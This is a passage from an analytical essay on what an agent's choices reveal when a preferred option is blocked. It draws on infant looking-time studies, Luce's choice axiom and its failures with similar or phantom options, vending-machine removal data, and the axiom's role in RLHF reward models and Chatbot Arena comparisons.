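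In the inaccessible-goal task, when the agent went to B, the 47 infants looked about equally long whether A was open or blocked (F(1,46) = 0.02, p = .891). In the goal-directed task, which corresponds to the benchmark's preference task, 48 infants looked longer when the agent switched to B, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049). An earlier experiment with 24 sessions found the same effect (p = .040).

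The contrast between these results is weaker than the p-values suggest. Even if the true effect were exactly as large as the one observed at p = .049, another study of the same size would reach significance only about half the time, so a similar effect in the blocked-object task could easily have gone undetected. If we treat the two results as independent and equally noisy, they differ by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 standard errors, which chance could produce. The study therefore gives no evidence that infants make the prediction, but it doesn't show that they don't, or even that they find this task harder than the other.

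Stojnić and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a difference. The first is that the change in the object's accessibility may itself have surprised infants. They would then look longer in the blocked trial, which would offset the effect of their surprise at the agent's switch in the open one. This is possible, but the two effects would have to be nearly equal to leave so small a difference. A control could measure the wall's own effect by enclosing the object the agent never chose and having the agent go to its usual one. Any looking beyond that for the same trip with both objects open would be due to the wall.

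Their other explanation is that infants took the test scene for a new place and did not carry the agent's goal over to it. In the preprint of *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues suggested that infants may have recognised that the agent could not reach the blocked object, taken this constraint as a sign of a new environment, and dropped their predictions.

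That version does not explain the result. An infant who dropped its predictions only when an object was blocked would, like the forgetful observer, have a surprise of 0.69 in the blocked trial and 2.30 in the open one. It would look longer at the open trial and pass the test. For the looking times to be equal, the infant must also have dropped its predictions when both objects were open, making its surprise 0.69 in both trials.

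The published paper has a broader version that can cover both trials, because it includes the rearrangement of obstacles between familiarisation and test as well as the blocked object. But the layout also changed throughout the familiarisation trials. If a new layout means a new place, infants had already seen the agent choose A in several places, and it is unclear why one more should have made them forget.

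A simpler possibility is that the infants never learned the preference. In the goal-directed task, the grid stayed the same and the agent went to A in about the same spot every time. In the inaccessible-goal task, infants had to notice that the agent kept going to A while the obstacles and both objects moved around. Infants who failed to notice this would have no expectation about either object when both were accessible. They would look equally long at the two test trials if they also failed to use the wall to rule out A. This explanation requires both failures, and the study tested neither directly.

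Lack of time to get used to the videos seems a less likely cause. In the benchmark's key-and-lock task, infants whose looking had fallen by half during familiarisation responded more as the researchers expected, but Stojnic and colleagues found no such relation in the other tasks. Infants also seem able to take walls into account, since in another task they looked longer when an agent that had been taking efficient routes around obstacles took a needlessly long one (p = .008). This shows some grasp of how obstacles affect a route, but using an obstacle to work out which object the agent will choose is a different ability.

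To help separate these possibilities, Stojnić and colleagues suggest repeating the goal-directed task with a large change in the obstacles between familiarisation and test. If infants still looked longer when the agent switched to B, a new layout alone would not be enough to make them stop attributing the preference to the agent. If they no longer looked longer, the inaccessible-goal result would have little to do with the enclosure.

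Bortoletto and colleagues count the inaccessible-goal task among those where IRENE's expectations generally align with infants'. But the infants' looking times did not detectably differ between the two outcomes, so they give little evidence of an expectation that IRENE could match. Hein and Diepold describe their own result more carefully, noting that the transformer distinguished the two outcomes while the infants were indifferent.

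Older infants do appear to take access into account in a simpler situation. According to *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Scott and Baillargeon found in 2013 that 16-month-olds expected an agent facing two identical objects to reach for the one in a container without a lid. The infants in that study were five months older, and the agent chose between containers instead of crossing a maze seen from above. More importantly, the objects were identical, so the infants did not have to set aside what they had learned about the agent's preference. An observer that knows only that barriers block access would make the same prediction.

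The lid also complicates the comparison. If the agent could have removed it, both objects were reachable, and the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would make them equally likely goals when the agent has no preference between them. The infants' expectation would then reflect the extra effort of opening the container, which the rule leaves out when it draws the goal. If the agent could not remove the lid, only one object was reachable, and the rule predicts what the infants expected, but so would any rule that excludes unreachable objects.

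## Whether the remaining options keep their relative odds

The tests on machines and infants used two objects, so blocking one left only one to choose. These tests can't show how an observer should divide the blocked object's probability among several others. The FEASIBILIZE step divides it in proportion to the probabilities the others already have, which keeps their relative odds the same. Psychologists and economists have argued over this assumption since 1959, and it fails predictably when some of the options resemble each other.

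### Luce's choice axiom

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Write P(x | S) for the probability that an agent picks x from the set S. For any two sets S and T that both contain x and y, his choice axiom requires

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

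Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use this form under another common name, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The axiom is equivalent to the assumption in the FEASIBILIZE step, which kept B three times as likely as C when θ was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and A disappeared. Under the axiom, the remaining probabilities can change only by a common factor. Since they must add to one, that factor is 1 divided by their old sum, and multiplying by it is renormalising. Conversely, renormalising satisfies the axiom, because dividing two probabilities by the same sum keeps their ratio the same.

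The softmax rule makes the assumption too. Decision Science News describes a consequence of the axiom called the ratio rule: each option has a positive strength, and the probability of picking it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths on offer. If we write each strength as e^(βu), where u is the option's value to the agent, the ratio rule becomes a softmax over options, and the odds between two of them are

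$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = e^{\beta (u_x - u_y)}$$

The right-hand side includes no third option. Any list of positive strengths can take this form, so an observer who models the choice of goals with a softmax accepts the axiom, perhaps unintentionally.

The ratio rule needs every strength to be positive, which excludes an agent that ranks A above B and B above C and never makes a mistake. That agent's θ is (1, 0, 0), so renormalising once A is gone gives 0/0, even though the agent would always go to B. A softmax with a very large β comes close to this agent, but an observer would hardly ever see it go to B or C while A is open.

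### Similar options replace one another

The standard counterexample comes from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Debreu used two recordings of the same piece of music, and that later writers replaced them with a red bus and a blue bus.

Half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take the red bus and a quarter take the blue bus, which runs on the same route at the same times. Then the red bus stops running. Renormalising divides the remaining shares, 1/2 and 1/4, by their total of 3/4, and predicts that 2/3 will drive and 1/3 will take the blue bus. For that to happen, two out of three red-bus riders would have to start driving even though the blue bus offers the same service. Nearly all of them will presumably take the blue bus, leaving about half the commuters in each group. The odds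 of car to blue bus then fall from 2:1 to about 1:1.

Xu and colleagues note that factors the observer cannot see lead to softmax choices only if each option's factor is independent of the others. This condition fails here because the two buses share such factors. A commuter who likes to read on the way, or whose car is at the garage, has a reason to take either bus. Most people on the red bus this morning have a reason of this kind, and it still applies after the red bus stops running.

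A population can break the axiom even if every member obeys it. Suppose half the commuters take the car with probability 0.9 and each bus with probability 0.05, while the other half take the car with probability 0.1 and each bus with probability 0.45. The town's overall shares are again 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When the red bus stops running, each person keeps the same relative odds between the car and the blue bus. The first group then drives with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, and the second with probability 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Across the town, 56 per cent drive and 44 per cent take the blue bus, whereas keeping the town's overall odds fixed would give 67 and 33 per cent.

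Keeping a separate record for each agent, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, accounts for differences between agents but not for a single agent whose tastes differ from day to day. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found something like this in seven language models on four tasks. A mixture of several rankings often explained a model's inconsistent choices better than one ranking with noise.

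### Sold-out products

Shops often run out of products, but rarely at random. Casas, Martinez-Jerez and Perrone (2024), in *Demand steering through the smokescreen of stockouts*, found evidence that retailers put less effort into restocking low-margin cigarettes, which pushes buyers towards brands with higher margins. An experimenter who wants to know what buyers choose when a product is missing therefore does better to remove the product deliberately than to rely on ordinary stockouts.

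Conlon and Mortimer (2019), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, did this with 66 snack machines in Chicago office buildings. They removed four popular products, one at a time, for two and a half to three weeks each, and estimated what fraction of each product's usual buyers switched to each alternative. The table compares their estimates for Snickers with what proportional division would predict from ordinary sales. The prediction assumes that a quarter of Snickers buyers would buy nothing, the figure Conlon and Mortimer use as their starting point.

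| Where Snickers buyers went | Proportional division (%) | Estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut M&M's | 5.1 | 18.4 |
| Twix | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| Rold Gold pretzels | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Planters nuts | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Animal crackers | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Bought nothing | 25.0 | 23.1 |

Peanut M&M's and Twix gained several times their proportional share, while animal crackers gained about as much as expected. In the raw sales figures, Cheetos normally outsold Twix by about 249 packets a week to 169, but Twix led by 294 to 261 in the weeks without Snickers. Under the axiom, removing Snickers could not have changed which of the two sold more.

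The estimates depend on assumptions. Before Conlon and Mortimer required the fractions to add up to 100 per cent, the figure for Twix was 41 per cent, and the positive fractions for all products totalled about 300 per cent. Demand varies from week to week, and the design had no untreated machines in the same building at the same time. Sales of Rold Gold pretzels were far above normal during all four removals, so their rise may have had little to do with the removal of Snickers. But the method starts from proportional division and departs from it only as far as the data require, so it is unlikely to have produced the large gains for Twix and peanut M&M's by itself.

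The other removals show that substitutes are hard to predict. When the machines ran out of Famous Amos chocolate chip cookies, the largest group of switchers (16 per cent) chose Sun Chips. Only 4 per cent chose the same brand's sandwich cookies, so grouping the snacks by category would have predicted these choices badly.

*Consumer Responses to "Favorite" Product Removal* reports that buyers who lost their favourite drink from a vending machine bought more products that were new to them and switched more often. Their past purchases are little help in predicting the odds that they would choose one untried drink over another.

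Surveys are a cheaper way to study the same question. Conlon and Mortimer describe data that Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes used in 2004, in which car buyers named the vehicle they would have bought if they had not bought the one they did. Conlon and Mortimer also used an earlier data set from the same economists, covering 21 years of American car sales, to simulate removing each car in turn. In a model that lets tastes differ between buyers, an average of 6 per cent of the removed car's buyers switched to its closest substitute, and 13 per cent bought no car. In a plain softmax, which obeys the axiom, only 0.5 per cent switched to the closest substitute, and 89 per cent bought no car, because most households don't buy one in any given year. Both sets of figures come from fitted models, but the second is hard to believe for people who were about to buy a car.

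### An option that stays in view

A separate problem is that a walled-off object is still visible. Psychologists call an option that people can see but cannot have a "phantom". Pratkanis and Farquhar reviewed the early research in 1992, and Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009) cite experiments by Highhouse (1996) and by Pettibone and Wedell (2000) in which phantoms changed the share of people who chose each available option.

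The usual experiment has three options, such as a flat near the station for £700 a month, a similar flat next door for £800, and a cheaper one far from town. The first is clearly better than the second, but neither better nor worse overall than the third. The agent then announces that the first flat has gone. In *The Phantom Decoy Effect in Perceptual Decision Making*, Trueblood and Pettibone (2015) summarise the common finding for consumer choices, which is that people tend to move towards the similar but inferior option, here the £800 flat, and away from the dissimilar one. This is odd, because the £800 flat becomes more popular even though it compares badly with the flat that has gone. In *Testing alternative explanations of phantom decoy effects*, Pettibone and Wedell (2007) set out to compare explanations for the effect.

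This failure differs from the one in the bus example, where the odds changed because an option went away. The odds between two available flats depend here on whether people saw a third flat that they could not rent. A rule that uses only the reachable set cannot produce this effect, however it divides the shares, because it must predict the same choice whether A is behind a wall or was never on the grid. The vending experiment may contain both effects, since Conlon and Mortimer put a card in front of each empty slot to apologise for the missing product.

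The size and direction of the effect are hard to predict. *The Impact of Phantom Decoys on Choices and Perceptions* reports that it depends on how the phantom compares with the other options and on whether people know it is unavailable, and that no existing theory explains the results well. For a student thesis, *Responses to Missed Opportunities*, Whitfield randomly assigned participants to shopping choices with or without an unavailable option. Which product people chose depended on how close that option was to the others and on whether they knew it was unavailable. Its presence also made them less likely to buy anything. For a blocked goal, this suggests that some agents who see A behind a wall will stay where they are, an outcome the original model leaves out.

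### Human comparisons of language-model answers

The axiom is also built into a common way of training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the best of two or more answers to a prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores each answer, by assuming that people choose by a softmax over the scores. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

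Xu and colleagues gave an example in which the remaining options don't keep their relative odds. Sixty per cent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 per cent another, and the menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular answers split their support and get 0.3 each, while the third gets 0.4. If one popular answer is removed, its supporters switch to the other popular answer, which then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Renormalising the original shares wrongly predicts that it will lose by 0.43 to 0.57. A reward model fitted to the three-way choices makes the same mistake and gives the less popular kind of answer the higher score.

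They then ran an experiment using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent. These annotators chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70 per cent of cases, whatever the size of the menu. When each menu had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the preferred answer about 70 per cent of the time. When each menu had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50 per cent. The three similar GPT-4 answers split 70 per cent of the choices, so each got about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent for the single short answer.

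Because the experiment used simulated annotators and results for one prompt, it demonstrates the mechanism more than it measures how often the mechanism causes harm. Xu and colleagues also say that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common set-up, where people compare answers two at a time. Pairwise comparisons can still cause problems, however. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trained policy almost always chose answer B over answer R, as the majority wanted, until the researchers added a third alternative to the training data. The policy then chose R almost every time. Failing to follow a group's preference differs from a change in one chooser's odds, but in both cases a single scale of scores is used to represent people who disagree. Pairwise data may not even reveal the disagreement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof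 that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers to do so.

The largest recent test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. If the axiom holds, each language model needs only one score, and two models' results against shared opponents determine how often one should beat the other. Bakshi and colleagues checked this on 1.8 million votes. For unrelated models, the slope of the actual log odds against the implied ones was 0.99, very close to the 1 that the axiom predicts. For versions of the same model, it was 1.28. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their decisive votes, while their other results implied 60.3 per cent. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies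 on the few details in which they differ, so a small advantage decides the vote.

The Arena presents only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot show what happens when an option enters or leaves a menu. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge answers to 200 prompts. They started with menus of three answers: a first answer, an outsider and an unrelated third. They then replaced the third with an answer from a near-copy of the model that wrote the first. Under the axiom, this should not change the odds between the outsider and the first answer. But the odds moved towards the outsider by about 10 per cent (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 0.16), because the near-copy took votes mainly from the first answer.

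Much of this shift may come from pooling different prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds only within the same prompt, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling prompts can shift the odds in the same way as pooling drivers and bus riders did in the town.

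*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives? (2026)* tested the axiom on Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Adding a clone of an existing option changed Jev's top choice in 15 per cent of items from a set of banking queries, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for other additions. Among contested items, clones changed the top choice in 31 per cent of cases and other additions in 14 to 16 per cent. Adding one option barely changed accuracy, so the axiom can fail often with little harm to the final answer.

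### When proportional division is good enough

The axiom cannot fail when there are only two objects, so its failure cannot cause errors in the benchmark or the infant study. It can fail if staying put counts as a third option. Conlon and Mortimer estimated that 21 to 36 per cent of buyers bought nothing across the four removals.

With more objects, much depends on how different they are and what the observer needs to predict. The slope of 0.99 for unrelated models is strong evidence that one score per option can work well when no options are near-copies. Even with near-copies included, correcting the Arena's scores for family relationships between models hardly changed the ranking. An observer who needs only the most likely second choice can therefore tolerate errors that would matter to one who needs exact odds.

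De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, compared the softmax with more flexible models on four sets of human choices. On hotel choices designed to provoke violations of the axiom, the best model cut prediction error (measured by negative log-likelihood) by 6.5 per cent. On choices among six hypothetical cars, which were not designed that way, the largest reduction was 1.7 per cent. Assuming the axiom may therefore make everyday predictions only slightly less accurate, but the observer cannot count on this when someone else chooses which options to offer.

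### What could replace it

The nested logit model keeps most of the softmax but puts similar options in groups, called nests. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where 1 gives back Luce's axiom and values near 0 mean that the members are almost interchangeable. If an option disappears, its nest keeps a weight of

$$W' = W \times r^{\lambda}$$

where *W* is the nest's combined probability before the removal and *r* is the fraction of it that belonged to the members that are left. The observer then renormalises over the nests. In the bus example, *W* is 1/2 and *r* is 1/2. With λ = 1, the blue bus keeps a weight of 1/4 and ends up with 1/3. As λ approaches 0, it keeps the full 1/2 and ends up level with the car.

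For the agent with θ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the probability that it goes to B when a wall blocks A depends on which object resembles A:

| Objects in the same nest | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If C is nearly a copy of A, C becomes the most likely choice, even though the agent used to choose it least often. With milder similarity, the difference is small. Bakshi and colleagues treat a λ of 0.8 to 0.9 as comparable to what they saw in the Arena. At a λ of 0.85, B's probability would be 0.78 if B resembled A and 0.69 if C did.

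Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, describes choice as a process instead of grouping the options. The agent picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Suppose A and C are both red, and redness has a weight of 0.35. Each option also has a feature of its own, with weight 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.05 for C. This agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, like the one above. But once A is out of reach, C's two features have a total weight of 0.4, against 0.3 for B's one feature, so the agent chooses C with probability 4/7.

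An observer could also describe the objects by their features and learn how much the agent values each feature. From eight trips to A, the observer could then infer that the agent may like red things, which favours C over B. Labels alone would give the observer no evidence about B against C. Using features doesn't by itself remove the axiom, because a softmax over values that depend only on each object's own features still keeps the odds fixed for any given agent. The observer's prediction can nevertheless depart from proportional division because it averages over several possible reasons for going to A, and each reason implies a different second choice.

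One of the models that De Peuter and colleagues tested lets the importance of each feature depend on the average features of the options on offer. It can represent cases that nested logit and elimination by aspects cannot. In their hypothetical example, 30 per cent of people choose a trip to London with free coffee over a trip to Paris, but 40 per cent choose it when London without coffee is also offered. Removing the worse London trip would then lower the share of the better one, which a rule that only redistributes the missing option's share could not predict. If the average also included objects that the agent can see but not reach, such a model could in principle represent phantoms too, though with more parameters to learn from the same few trials.

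A full test of the axiom takes a lot of data. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's original result needs choices from every possible set of options, which most experiments cannot collect. Three objects form four sets with more than one member, but ten form 1,013. A smaller experiment would be enough to test the case of a blocked goal. An experimenter could show an agent choosing among A, B and C until the odds of B to C are clear, then wall off A. The only difference between conditions would be whether B or C looks like A. Proportional division predicts the same odds of B to C in both conditions, while nested logit and elimination by aspects predict a shift towards the option that looks like A.

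## What a constrained choice reveals

After the ninth trial of the opening example, the observer can either count the agent's trip to B like any other or leave its estimate of 9/10 for A unchanged. The argument for leaving it unchanged is short:

1. A choice is evidence about preferences only so far as other preferences would have made that choice less likely.
2. When one option is left and the agent cannot decline it, the agent makes the same choice whatever it prefers.
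3. That choice is therefore no evidence about what the agent prefers.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to learn about preferences from such a trial has to reject one of the premises.

### When a choice counts as evidence

The claim about likelihood is Bayes' rule in words. Writing *c* for the choice and *R* for the reachable set,

$$P(\theta \mid c, R) = P(\theta) \times \frac{P(c \mid \theta, R)}{P(c \mid R)}$$

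The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over every θ the observer considers possible. Preferences that made the choice likelier than average gain probability, and those that made it less likely lose probability. When A is unavailable, renormalising gives B a probability of 1 under every θ, so the average is also 1 and the observer's beliefs about θ don't change.

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives a less extreme case. Someone chooses a bag of four different candies, including candy X, over a bag with a single candy of another kind. Nearly everyone would make that choice, so it is weak evidence that the person likes X.

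A choice can also reveal nothing about whether a person likes X when there are plenty of options. If every bag contains X, the person's choice may show which other candies they like, but not whether they like X, because X adds the same amount to every bag. So the number of options matters less than whether the preference could have changed the choice.

The formula takes *R* as given, but sometimes the agent helped determine it. If a restaurant serves only one dish, a diner's decision to eat there may reveal a lot, but an observer who sees only the order learns nothing from it.

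An uninformative trial also doesn't erase the evidence from earlier trials, so the estimate stays at 0.9. The forgetful observer in the benchmark examples mistakenly resets it to 1/2.

### Repeated trips to the only open object

A single miscounted trial changes the estimate only a little, but the error grows if the wall stays up. The observer's eight trials plus the added ones give counts of 9 for A and 1 for B. An observer that ignores the wall adds one to B's count on each blocked trial, so after *k* blocked trials its estimate for A is 9/(10 + *k*).

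| Blocked trials, all ending at B | Estimate for A, correct observer | Estimate for A, observer who ignores the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

From the ninth blocked trial on, the mistaken observer infers that the agent prefers B. After sixteen blocked trials it is about 95 per cent sure, although the agent went to A every time it was free to choose. More blocked trials would make it more confident. If the wall came down after the sixteenth and the agent went straight back to A, the observer would need to see eight such trips before its estimate returned to 50 per cent.

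Zhi-Xuan and colleagues evidently had the correct behaviour in mind, since they hoped to show in a later version of their paper that the estimated preference does not change when only one object is accessible. The 2022 paper doesn't specify how to count a blocked trial, and the benchmark doesn't test this because the blocked trial is always last.

### Refusing, waiting and opening the barrier

The premise that the agent could not decline is the weakest part of the argument. It holds on the benchmark's grid, where every trial ends at an object, but few real situations are like that. Someone who finds her usual café closed can go to another one or go without coffee.

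In *Decision factors that support preference learning*, Jern and Kemp treat taking the only bag of candy on offer as uninformative, because they stipulate that the person has to take it. Outside their task, most people could turn the bag down, so accepting it would be some evidence that they like what is inside.

If the agent could have stayed put, its trip to B shows that it prefers B to getting nothing. The trip still doesn't show that the agent prefers B to A, as the observer who ignored the wall concluded, because A was out of reach.

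The case is different when the agent could wait or remove the barrier, because it could then still get A with some time or effort. Suppose the key to A's enclosure is some distance away. The observer thinks the agent's preference for A is equally likely to be mild or strong, and expects an agent with a mild preference to fetch the key 20 per cent of the time and one with a strong preference to fetch it 90 per cent of the time. The agent ignores the key and goes to B. This is eight times as likely if the preference is mild as if it is strong (0.8 against 0.1), so the observer should now be 89 per cent sure that it is mild. Without a key, the agent would have gone to B in either case, and the observer would have stayed at 50 per cent.

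The observer learns here how much the agent cares about A. Because θ does not represent this, an observer who tracks only θ cannot record the most useful information from the trial.

Failed attempts are also informative. An agent that pushes at the wall for a minute and then goes to B makes the same final choice as one that goes directly, but the pushing, like the student's detour in the food-truck study, is good evidence of what it wanted. The argument shows only that arriving at B is uninformative when no other outcome was possible, and an observer usually sees more than the arrival.

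### Updating with a third option

When two options remain, the observer can learn from which one the agent chooses. Suppose the agent has gone to A eight times with A, B and C all open, which gives counts of 9, 1 and 1. A wall now encloses A, and the agent goes to B.

Under the choice axiom, the probability of this choice is θ_B/(θ_B + θ_C), which depends only on how the agent divides its choices between B and C. Under a flat Dirichlet prior, that division gives no information about how often the agent picks A, so the estimate for A stays at 9/11. The usual counting rule, applied to B and C alone, raises the estimate of B's share of the remainder from 1/2 to (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

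| What the observer does with the trip to B | A | B | C | B's share of B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1/2 |
| Updates correctly | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2/3 |
| Counts it like any other trip | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2/3 |
| Leaves it out | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1/2 |

Plain counting compares B with C correctly but wrongly lowers the estimate for A from 9/11 to 9/12. Leaving the trial out keeps the estimate for A correct but discards what the agent's choice revealed about B and C. Both errors grow with repetition. After the agent goes to B on eight blocked trials, plain counting estimates 0.47 for both A and B, while the correct figures are 0.82 for A and 0.16 for B. An observer who left out all eight trials would still expect the agent to choose C half the time on the next blocked trial.

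The calculation is the same if C is staying put rather than a third object. After the trip to B, the observer's probability that the agent would pick B over nothing rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability for A doesn't change.

This causes a problem for the counting method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their update as exact and conjugate, meaning that the observer's beliefs keep the same mathematical form after each trial, so the observer only has to add one to a count. With two objects this can always work, because the observer can add one when both were open and skip the trial when only one was.

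With three objects, no set of counts gives the right beliefs after a blocked trip to B. The counts for B and C must still add up to 2 to leave the beliefs about A exactly as they were, but they must be 2 and 1, which add up to 3, to reflect one observed choice of B over C.

The observer can avoid this problem by keeping two tallies. One compares A with everything else (9 to 2), and the other compares B with C (2 to 1). A trip with all three objects open counts in the first tally, and also in the second if the agent picks B or C. A trip with A blocked counts only in the second. The result is exact as long as A is the only object that walls ever enclose. If A is blocked on some trips and B on others, the tallies overlap, and the observer has to work out the probabilities numerically, for instance by trying many values of θ. This takes little computation for three objects, but it requires handling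 individual values of θ, which the tallies otherwise avoid.

The three-object update, unlike the argument about a single remaining option, depends on the choice axiom. If A and B are both red, a trip to B might suggest that the agent likes red things, and the estimate for A should then rise a little.

### What has to vary to recover a ranking

The observer learned nothing about whether the agent prefers B to C from eight trips to A with everything open, but got some information from a single trip with A walled off. An experimenter who wants the whole ranking therefore has good reason to block the favourite. If the agent never makes mistakes and its order of preference is stable, the experimenter can rank ten objects in nine rounds by letting it choose, removing what it chose, and repeating.

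To infer the preferences of an agent that chooses with some randomness, an observer has to see it choose from each set several times, and the sets have to overlap. Two objects are linked if the agent could reach both on the same trial. The observer has some basis for comparing two objects if they are connected, directly or through other linked objects, but none if they fall into separate groups. An agent that chooses only between A and B on some days and only between C and D on others might like both A and B more than C and D, or less, and its choices would look the same.

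The choice axiom lets an observer use indirect links to compare objects that were never offered together. In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences* (Hu, Lucas and colleagues, 2015), a puppet chose A over C five times out of five and B over C seven times out of ten, but never had to choose between A and B. Adding one to each count gives odds of 6 to 1 for A over C and 8 to 4 (2 to 1) for B over C. If the odds between two objects are the same in every set, as the axiom assumes, the observer can divide 6 by 2 to get odds of 3 to 1 for A over B. Of the 31 children who watched, 25 thought the puppet liked A more, although it had picked B more often.

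This step is unjustified without the axiom or a substitute for it. A and B both beat C, but that alone doesn't show how they would compare with each other. If B and C were near-copies, the odds of 2 to 1 might overstate B's advantage, as with related language models in the Chatbot Arena votes.

The prior matters a good deal here too, because C never beat A. Adding five to each count instead of one would lower the odds for A over B to about 1.3 to 1.

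Assuming the axiom lets the observer work with far less data. Nine overlapping pairs are enough to link ten objects. Errors add up along a chain of pairs, so in practice it is better to use more pairs than the minimum.

A recent experiment on language models shows how easily gaps arise in what choices reveal. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 questions in ten categories. The 900 pairs covered every combination of two categories. But they matched questions by number, so they paired the first question in a category only with the first question in each of the others. The questions therefore form 20 separate groups of ten, each with one question from every category. This is enough to rank the categories, but the pairs alone cannot show whether a model would prefer the first question in one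 category to the second question in another.

### How adults judge what someone passed over

Jern and colleagues tested whether people draw inferences of this kind. They drew up 47 choices among one to five options, covering every distinct choice with up to five items that met a few restrictions. The chosen option always included an item X. 85 students ranked the choices, printed on cards, by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. For about half the students, the items were candies. For the others, they were electric shocks at different places on the body, and the students judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

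The students' average order for candies shows how closely they paid attention to the alternatives. In the choices below, the person always took a bag that contained only X.

| What the person passed over | Position, from 1 (weakest evidence) to 47 (strongest) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there was only one bag | 5 |
| One bag with one other candy | 34 |
| Two bags with one candy each | 38 |
| Three bags with one candy each | 40 |
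| Four bags with one candy each | 42 |
| One bag with four candies | 47 |

The person takes the same action in every row, and only the rejected options differ. Giving up four candies in one bag counted for more than turning down four single candies, which makes sense because only the first choice left the person with fewer candies than they could have had.

The five choices with a single bag ranked lowest, and the eight choices in which every bag contained X ranked just above them. As Jern, Lucas and Kemp noted in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report of the candy rankings, the students placed all thirteen uninformative choices below the other 34. The model treats the thirteen as equal, but the students apparently found it more obvious that they had learned nothing when there was only one bag to choose.

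Jern and colleagues compared the rankings with a model that gives each item a value, adds up the values for each option, assumes a softmax choice and applies Bayes' rule. The model's rank correlation with the average order was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. They also ranked the choices using only one part of the calculation at a time. Ranking by how likely the choice would be for someone who liked X best gave a correlation of −0.51 for candies. It put taking the only bag at the top because someone who loves X is certain to take it, even though everyone else is too. Ranking by how surprising the choice was overall did better, at 0.74, but it placed some choices high even though every bag contained X. People's judgements seem to reflect both parts, as the premise about likelihood requires.

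The support is weaker for shocks. The students agreed less with one another in that condition. For 21 of the 39 students whose rankings Jern and colleagues analysed there, a single surface feature, such as the number of options turned down, predicted the order at least as well as the model, so some of these students may have used a rule of thumb.

A second experiment repeated and extended a 1974 study in which Darren Newtson asked people to compare two choosers. Jern and colleagues assigned 160 people online to eight comparisons, 20 to each. In one comparison, Lee takes a bag with candy X and another candy, and turns down two bags with two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X and turns down two bags with one candy each. Lee gave up more candies, which suggests a stronger preference for X, but he also got a second candy that might explain his choice. Newtson found that people attributed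 the stronger preference to the person in Rachel's position, but he had no explanation for this. The new participants also attributed the stronger preference to Rachel (p = .010).

The model makes the same prediction. If Rachel likes X as much as anyone can like a candy, no single candy can beat it. Lee might like X just as much and still find more value in one of the other pairs, so his choice depends less on X. But the difference is tiny. If candies can only be worth 1 or 2, with a 40 per cent chance of 2, the probability that X is worth 2 becomes 0.556 for Rachel and 0.545 for Lee. People's judgements went in the predicted direction in all eight comparisons, but 20 people in each were too few to establish which effects were larger. In the first report of the results, Jern and Kemp used a different statistical test, and the smallest of the eight effects fell just short of significance (p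 = .059).

### Forced choices in tests of language models

Researchers who study language models' preferences usually give the models two options and require an answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such choices to argue that models have coherent value systems. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others.

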